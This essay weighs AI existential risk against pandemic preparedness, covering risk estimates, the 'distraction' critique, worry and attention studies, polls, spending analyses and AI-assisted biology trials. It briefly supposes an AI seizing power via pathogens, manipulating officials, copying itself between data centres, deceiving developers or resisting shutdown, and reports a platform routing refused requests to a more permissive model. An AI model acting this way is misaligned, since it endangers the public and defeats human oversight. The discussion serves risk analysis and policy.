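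He has since moved somewhat towards the sceptics. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part I*, he calls direct extinction unlikely even from exotic threats. He now thinks most existential risk from biology is indirect, through an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an AI that uses biological weapons to take over. Cotra's 1 to 3 per cent probably excluded such takeovers. If the biological risk without them were only 0.5 per cent, the break-even ratio at equal tractability would rise to 50, although biodefence would still have the benefit of making takeover harder.

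Forecasters disagree even more widely. In a tournament cited by 80,000 Hours, different groups' median estimates of the chance of human extinction from a biological event ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. Anyone who adopts the lowest figure for biology should also use that group's figure for AI, which may also be lower than Cotra's. The groups differed much less on the chance of a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which they put at about 1 to 3 per cent. That estimate is more relevant for people who care mainly about those alive today.

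### The answer from the AI side

It may still be better for the next person to work on AI if AI poses the larger risk and leaves less time to act. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that pathogens are very unlikely to cause extinction in the next few decades, and that most of any such risk this century comes after 2050. It says AI that transforms society will probably arrive sooner, citing a forecast by Cotra herself. On this view, people should work on AI now, and others can deal with the worst pathogens later. The paper makes an exception for people whose skills are poorly suited to AI work.

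Success with AI could also make biodefence cheaper. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part I*, Snyder-Beattie recalls the researcher Carl Shulman's idea that a society made rich by advanced AI could quickly build cities as secure as the safest laboratories. Snyder-Beattie used to think protection on this scale would have to wait for that wealth. He now believes existing respirators and air filters could protect a household even from mirror bacteria, and that protecting tens of millions of people may be affordable today.

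But AI may also bring the biological danger sooner. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that even a 10 per cent chance that AI will speed up the creation of biological weapons would justify a sprint, and he set a target of about two and a half years for his plan. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part II*, he adds that AIs acting on their own might become a larger source of biological risk than any human group. According to Cotra, his estimates already allowed for superintelligence arriving soon.

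If both deadlines are close, the case for AI depends more on the size of the risk. If that risk is 30 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for pandemics, with 1,000 people working on AI and 160 on the worst pandemics, biosecurity would have to be about five times as tractable as AI risk before the next person did more good there.

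## The view that concern about superintelligence draws attention from other problems

Todd and Cotra disagree about where the next person should work, but both regard AI as the greater danger. Many critics consider that danger so remote that talking about it does harm, because it takes up time and news coverage that better-established problems need. Most of them mean the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked videos. Richards and colleagues make the same argument about "climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or migration crises".

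This criticism became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that responds to it, cites a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and critics in the *Washington Post* who complained of an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

### The critics' case

Richards and colleagues think extinction has an unfair advantage when problems compete for politicians' and researchers' limited time. Priorities usually depend on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. But if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outranks every other problem. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the punishment for unbelief lasts forever. Governments do not normally reason this way. A large asteroid could also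 end humanity, but they spend relatively little on deflecting one because a strike is so unlikely.

The objection that this concern depends on infinite stakes applies only to people who think the danger is tiny. Todd puts the risk above 5 per cent and Cotra puts it at 20 to 30 per cent, so both can treat it as a high priority without assuming infinite stakes. Most people do not seem to treat extinction as infinitely bad either. In surveys in the United States and China, respondents thought the chance of extinction this century would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median American respondent estimated the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent.

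Richards and colleagues also point out that a rule against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but could make it harder to require transparency from AI companies or prevent monopolies. A conflict like this can arise even when legislators have time for both subjects.

They argue that giving priority to extinction may weaken work on known harms, but that the reverse "is not true". This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, since an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their claim needs some further support, such as their argument that extinction is frightening enough to distort people's judgement. They would still keep some research on the danger, and object only to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war.

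In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that speculative catastrophes dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and that these meetings shaped debate around the world. Meanwhile, researchers were documenting discrimination, exploited workers and environmental damage. The team reviewed 167 papers, sorted the harms into 14 categories, and called the mismatch between the documented harms and the official agenda a "visibility gap".

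Their review shows that there was plenty of research for the summits to discuss. They did not measure how much time the summits gave to each subject, so that part of the comparison rests on their own reading of events.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the charge of distraction into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction by AI has four effects. The second is that, if such talk has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

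| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves | Executives were already powerful, and those in tobacco and energy usually played dangers down |
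| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | There is little sign of this, and Google's chief executive called biased results from its image generator "unacceptable" |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | California's governor signed bills on faked videos and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about investment is the most convincing, because ChatGPT came out months before the surge of warnings. The reply about California is weaker. A governor can only veto a bill that the legislature has passed, so the bill on catastrophic risk had already used up legislators' time, which the critics say is scarce.

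Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, since a broad concern about AI can bring more attention to all its risks. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

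Their argument covers only present harms from AI. Applied to pandemics, the charge needs four premises:

1. Politicians, journalists and the public have a limited amount of attention for dangers.
2. Warnings about superintelligence take up a noticeable part of it.
3. Some of that part would otherwise have gone to pandemics.
4. It would have done more good there.

Evidence can test the third premise, that concern about superintelligence displaces attention to other problems. The fourth depends on how large the two risks are. Someone who accepts Cotra's figures could grant the first three premises and still think the attention is justified, while Richards and colleagues accept the fourth because they consider extinction by AI extremely unlikely. People can therefore agree on every fact about attention and still disagree about whether concern about superintelligence is a distraction.

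### Interest in present harms during 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an analysis that appeared online in late 2023 for evidence that concern about present harms held up. Interest in extinction by AI had jumped that spring, after the call for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement. If attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen or grown more slowly.

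The analysis found little sign of this. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Prominent critics of present-day AI gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and large foundations kept funding their organisations.

The analysis then used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, across 14 search topics that included particular harms, critics and organisations. More interest in extinction was associated with slightly fewer searches for AI ethics and copyright, and more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The other ten topics showed no clear effect.

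These results are weak evidence. ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so searches for bias might have risen even faster without the talk of extinction. The model corrects for this only if no hidden factor affects both kinds of search, and the author concedes that such factors probably exist. The analysis also covers only the few months after the surge of warnings, and its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction.

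### Three experiments with headlines

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden factors by randomly assigning what each participant reads. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, each with different participants, run online in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

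Each person in the main groups read five headlines with a short introduction to each story. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read differed in content but not in tone.

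In the first study, participants then rated statements about how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question combined two judgments, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05.

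| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
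| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they also distracted people from present harms, the seven estimates in the lower part of the table should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly different from zero. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly misses statistical significance. It is less than 5 per cent of the scale's range, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

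People in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about AI's present harms. They are weaker evidence about competition for news space, because no headlines about bias were removed to make room for ones about extinction, as happens on a front page. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first.

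The reported results did not cover pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about the importance of other societal issues, which comes closer to the question of pandemics, but their article does not report the results.

### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied the same question with other pairs of dangers. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so greater fear of one threat leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and it seemed to fit the drop in concern about climate change during the 2008 recession.

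If worry is finite in this way, fear of AI could reduce support for preparing for pandemics. In a survey of Americans, *Credible Threat* found that people who saw a new coronavirus as more threatening were more willing to have the government fund research against it. The same was true of climate change.

COVID-19 was a severe test of the hypothesis. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked about the biggest future threat to the world, 55 per cent of people chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

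Other events may have sustained concern about the climate, since those 14 months also included large protests and the Australian wildfires. However, the views of people who had heard about these events did not change differently from the views of those who had not.

Attention to climate change, however, fell during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that people in the United States shared 80 per cent fewer links about climate change on Facebook as COVID-19 spread that spring. Sharing recovered briefly during the autumn's wildfires.

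In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but found limited evidence that worry is.

Two studies of Twitter give the original hypothesis more support. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) found that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted less about climate change and expressed less fear and anger when they did. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found a similar pattern in nearly 24 million tweets, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years. But the most anxious users may have switched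 to posting about the virus, which would leave calmer people posting about the climate even if nobody's feelings had changed. Surveys of the same people over time avoid that problem.

A new threat can even increase worry about an old one. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* calls this affect generalisation, meaning that fear of one danger spreads to related ones. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys from just before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with surveys from that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 European Union countries and fell in none.

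If a pandemic that shut people in their homes did not make them worry less about the climate, warnings about AI are unlikely to make them worry much less about pandemics. However, Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had already become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Pandemics may not have the same standing now that COVID-19 has receded.

The evidence on attention supports the critics better. Tweets that mentioned "covid" made up 1.5 per cent of the British total, while the share about climate fell by only 0.08 percentage points. Even if every lost climate tweet had become one about COVID-19, these would account for only about a twentieth of the COVID-19 share. The rest came from other topics, yet climate change still lost more than half of its share. A very large new subject can therefore greatly reduce attention to a small one, even when it draws nearly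 all of its own attention from other subjects. Pandemic preparedness is a small subject in most years, so it could lose attention in the same way. But superintelligence has never dominated conversation as COVID-19 did in 2020, so any effect on attention to pandemics is probably much smaller.

### Polls on the causes of human extinction

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, a pandemic, climate change and an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. The published percentages imply that fewer than one in 500 would have been if these worries were independent. Some respondents may have said they were concerned about every cause without much thought, but the gap is so large that worries about different disasters probably tend to go together. The poll compares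 different people at one moment, so it does not show how a person's other worries change when they become more worried about AI.

Polls repeated over time are better for testing whether concern about one risk draws attention from others. In January 2022, YouGov asked people in Britain to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Forty-three per cent chose nuclear war, 42 per cent climate change and 30 per cent a pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, the share choosing nuclear war rose to 61 per cent, while the shares choosing other answers barely changed.

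Many people could add nuclear war without dropping another answer, even with a limit of three choices. In YouGov (2022), which gives the January results in full, the eight most common answers add up to 191 per cent, or about two choices per person.

COVID-19 hardly affected how many Britons named a pandemic when asked about human extinction. According to YouGov, the share rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Over the same period, support for government plans against a pandemic rose by 11 points, to 84 per cent. People can therefore become much keener on preparing for a pandemic without thinking it more likely to end humanity, so answers about extinction are a poor guide to support for preparedness.

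Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, cites a 2023 US poll by YouGov in which 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 38 per cent climate change and 17 per cent AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 Americans in August of that year, 55 per cent again picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. The four-point fall for climate change may be due to chance in polls of this size.

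Fear of AI has since grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If fear of AI displaces fear of pandemics, liberals' worry about pandemics should have fallen since 2023 relative to conservatives'. A pollster could check this by asking both groups the 2023 question again.

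The wording of a poll can also create the appearance of competition. When people must choose their top concerns, an issue can slip down the list even as more people consider it serious. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports a survey that asked 40,000 people in 50 countries for their top three concerns. Fifty-two per cent included war and 31 per cent included climate change, which had fallen further behind the leading concern since 2022. But when Gallup asked people to rate the threat from climate change by itself, 75 per cent called it very or somewhat serious in 2025, the highest share since the series began in 2019.

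### What governments discuss

Parliaments have limited time, so ministers and committee chairs have to put some subjects first, and a danger may not get a hearing even if voters care about it. The critics could therefore be right about political time even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public.

The AI Safety Summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare the AI summit to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others.

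Politicians elsewhere addressed present harms that year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on faked videos, election interference and workers' rights. At least some legislators agreed with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, reports that the UK's House of Lords called fears of an apocalypse exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

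All these examples concern how governments divide their time between different problems with AI. Ministers and experts who discuss extinction for an hour at an AI summit could have spent that hour on bias, but they would not have spent it on vaccines, because a summit about AI has no session on vaccines. Pandemics and AI compete for a prime minister's time and a place on a legislature's calendar, where both also compete with wars, taxes and everything else. Even if the critics are right about the summit, it doesn't follow that pandemics received less attention.

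A more direct test would be to count the hearings and bills on pandemic preparedness before and after the spring of 2023, but the result would be hard to interpret. The World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over on 5 May 2023, 25 days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so legislators who lost interest in pandemics that summer may have done so because the emergency had ended.

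## The view that the two kinds of work help each other

In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (September 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the danger from AI makes pandemic preparation more valuable. Someone repairing a washing machine gets further with a tutor who can help at each step than with a manual, and Tabarrok expects AI to be that kind of tutor in the laboratory. He concludes that AI will magnify the power of small groups, whether or not they mean harm. He notes that COVID-19 may have begun with a research accident, though nobody has proved it.

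AI companies try to stop their models from helping with dangerous biology. Tabarrok accepts that some of these safeguards seem to have worked, but he worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A vaccine protects people no matter which model an attacker used.

He wants governments to test wastewater for new diseases and to use prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as outbreaks. Researchers would develop libraries of vaccines in advance and plan human challenge trials, which test a vaccine quickly by infecting volunteers. When a disease appeared, a Pandemic Trust Fund would already hold the money to fight it. Temporary partnerships with companies would speed up the response, as Operation Warp Speed did for COVID-19 vaccines in the United States.

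Tabarrok does not trust politicians to act quickly in a crisis, so he favours public warning signals and resources prepared in advance. He says these measures are fairly cheap and need little continuing attention. If so, they should take up little of the political time that Richards and colleagues worry about.

Tabarrok mostly uses "AI safety" to mean protection from people who misuse AI. Defences against pandemics might also reduce superintelligence risk by hindering an AI that tried to use biology to seize power. Managing the two risks may also require similar institutions, such as those for early warning, incident reporting and emergency powers. Trustworthy advanced AI might speed up vaccine development and the detection of new diseases.

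### People who misuse AI

Some evidence comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes five cases of researchers using its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses. The other two mainly concerned toxins, which have little bearing on pandemics because they do not spread from person to person. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm, and the same research could lead to new medicines. But they reached Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, and some hid what they were working on.

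In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a customer had the newer Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. In the third, a platform served dozens of researchers. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

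Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases do not show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It was confident that its 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous research, but it is no longer confident of this for its newest models.

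These cases support Tabarrok's doubts about relying on safeguards, because one company's filters cannot stop a user from switching to a rival's model. They do not show that AI brought anyone closer to making a weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured more directly how much AI helps beginners. The research group Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models, with safety filters switched off. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the later weeks.

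Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

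AI helps beginners far more with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, a researcher from the Active Site trial noted that o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

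Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when an AI's answer is wrong, or know what to ask next. Practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone else do them. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Bad advice from the models also explains part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent, so the practical work was probably less of a barrier than it had seemed.

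Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A beginner with a current model might therefore do better than those in the trial, but a reanalysis of old conversations cannot show by how much. Testing one model at a time may also miss some of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining general AI systems with specialised biological software may create abilities that neither has alone.

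In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial of this kind found that AI made novices five times as successful. The range from the 2025 trial is well below a fivefold effect, but that trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

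Suppose a stock of masks would prevent half the deaths in any human-caused outbreak. If AI doubles the chance of such an outbreak, the same masks can be expected to prevent twice as many deaths at no extra cost. Tabarrok's argument does not depend on AI already being useful to terrorists, because masks and vaccines take years to prepare and AI models are improving quickly.

### An AI that turns to biology

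Biological defences lower superintelligence risk only if an AI would use a pathogen to take control. Cotra allowed for this possibility, and Snyder-Beattie now thinks it accounts for much of the existential risk from biology. Nobody can test such a scenario, so any estimate of how much the defences would help depends on guesses.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the AI risk, or 2.5 percentage points, came through biological weapons. Defences that stopped half of these attacks would remove 1.25 points if the AI had no other plan. But an AI capable of threatening humanity could try something else, such as attacking computer networks or manipulating officials. If it then succeeded by another route half the time, the defences would remove only about 0.6 points.

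That would still be a large benefit. Halving Cotra's 2 per cent risk from pandemics removes one percentage point, so the effect on AI risk would increase the value of the same defences by more than half. If only a hundredth of the AI risk depended on biology, the extra benefit would be 0.06 percentage points, too little to affect anyone's choice of career.

Some defences would work better than others against a clever opponent. A vaccine library covers only the diseases its makers anticipated, so an AI could look for one they had missed. Snyder-Beattie's plan starts with masks, which work against any airborne pathogen, so it seems better suited to this danger than Tabarrok's list. Tabarrok's measures would probably do more against natural outbreaks, which happen more often.

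Controls on synthetic DNA could hinder both a terrorist and a hostile AI, since either might need a company to make the DNA. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that British ministers planned to regulate the use of AI in making synthetic DNA, possibly through a new law on biological weapons.

### Early warning and emergency powers

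The UK government already handles part of the two problems together. The achievements of its Biological Security Strategy, listed in *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026), include genetic tests that help hospitals detect health threats quickly, a "Biothreats Radar" that brings reports together, and work to reduce the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons. The same officials can therefore plan for a natural outbreak and for one that AI helped to cause.

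Incident reports from AI companies could also give health agencies early warning. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see signs of dangerous research that governments cannot, and it shared findings from its investigations with the authorities and other AI companies. A law requiring such reports could cover models that deceive their developers or resist being switched off. Biologists could do little with reports about such models, so the government would need other experts to read them.

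The equipment is harder to share. A wastewater laboratory cannot detect an AI copying itself to another data centre. Emergency powers would differ too, since a health minister may need to close schools, while an official dealing with a runaway AI may need to cut off its computers. Both officials would need legal authority to act before they are certain of the danger.

Tabarrok's idea of deciding in advance what will trigger a response might work for AI too. A law could require a company to pause training if a model failed certain safety tests, just as detecting a new pathogen in wastewater could release money from a trust fund. But each danger would need its own trigger.

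In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley welcome a more general approach. A 2022 US bill would require a single committee of government agencies to assess global catastrophic risks and recommend responses to Congress. Such a committee could save officials and policy generalists from doing the same work twice, though it would save virologists and machine learning researchers much less work.

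### Faster vaccines and detection

Jaan Tallinn has claimed that getting AI right would help with other existential risks. This is most plausible for pandemics, because an AI that could do the work of many biologists might find new vaccines and treatments much faster.

Experiments still take time. OpenAI points out that most advances in biology depend on laboratory work, whereas researchers can often check a mathematical idea without an experiment. When the company worked with a biosecurity start-up to see how GPT-5 would improve a standard laboratory procedure, the model needed several rounds of real experiments to improve it. Tabarrok adds that faster science doesn't guarantee faster defence, since someone must still test, approve and deliver a vaccine. He doubts that the institutions responsible will keep up with the technology.

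Efforts to prevent misuse can also slow this work down. Anthropic says that a filter cannot reliably distinguish, from a technical question, a scientist who wants to cure a disease from one who wants to cause it. Strict filters therefore block some people trying to develop vaccines. Anthropic proposes checking who users are and giving the most powerful biological tools only to those it trusts.

It is unclear how much credit for faster vaccines should go to people who work on controlling AI. If companies would give medical researchers the same systems anyway, better control adds little to vaccine development, though it may prevent a disaster later. Better control adds much more if governments would otherwise keep the systems out of laboratories as too dangerous.

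### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a laboratory that will bring together specialists in AI and biology. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says they will begin with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will work on natural outbreaks as well as dangers that AI makes worse.

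The headline figure is up to £300 million, but only a third of that is money.

| Contributor | Announced value | What it will provide |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Research collaboration and possible access to its models |
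| Basecamp Research | None given | Biological AI models and expertise |

Credits let the laboratory use a company's models or computers without paying. The laboratory cannot use them to pay a biologist's salary or buy masks, and the companies may spend less than the credits' face value to supply them. Stan (2026) adds in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government did not name a director, a site or a start date, or say how many years the £100 million would cover.

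The laboratory is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Concern about AI therefore seems to have brought new money to biosecurity. In the notation used earlier, this would make *d* negative, because effort on one problem increased effort on the other. This is only a guess, since nobody knows what ministers would have spent on biosecurity without the package.

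The laboratory's first tasks will do more to reduce pandemic risk than to help control superintelligence. The laboratory could even compete with the AI Security Institute for staff, because both want people who understand the most advanced models.

### Why governments could spend more on both

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on catastrophic risks in general. They base their argument on cost-benefit analysis, the method US agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The argument does not depend on the interests of future generations.

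They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. That gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They list measures that the government could take and add up the cost over ten years.

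| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic programmes from President Biden's 2023 budget, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to look for new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |

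The total is about $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion to be cautious. They assume that all this work would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years:

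$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half, even counting only people who live in the United States. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. They don't calculate the figure from the effects of each measure, but they think it is closer to five in 1,000. At $400 billion, the programme would still break even if the figure were about 0.6 in 1,000.

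Even if the whole programme is worthwhile, some parts may not be. The biological measures make up about 94 per cent of the listed cost, so they need their own justification. Shulman and Thornley base one on COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

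AI makes up only about 3 per cent of the listed cost. By the same method, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade. So a government would not need to cut its pandemic programmes to fund AI safety on this scale.

Governments do not fund everything that passes such a test. Shulman and Thornley note that a 2021 plan for $2.7 billion of pandemic prevention disappeared from President Biden's main spending bill before the bill became law. Politicians gain little from preventing a disaster that voters do not expect. If Congress agrees to spend only a fixed sum on catastrophic risks, work on AI and work on pandemics compete for that money. Private donors with a fixed budget also have to choose between them.

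### When success at one makes the other less valuable

Shulman and Thornley also point out that measures against the same danger often make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point, and so would a detection network that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe. Once either is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point.

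AI safeguards and biological defences also partly replace each other, even though they share an aim. If filters stopped every attempt to misuse AI, there would be fewer outbreaks for masks and vaccines to contain. Tabarrok is right that a greater danger from AI makes pandemic preparation more valuable, but work that reduces that danger makes preparation less valuable again.

For someone who cares about the distant future, work on AI risk makes it more valuable to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity, because humanity is then more likely to survive AI as well. Suppose this work cut the risk of extinction from AI from 25 to 15 per cent. The chance of surviving AI would rise from 75 to 85 per cent, so preventing the pandemic would become about 13 per cent more valuable. This holds even if the researchers on the two problems never meet, but the effect is small unless the risk from AI is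 very large.

### One person's year

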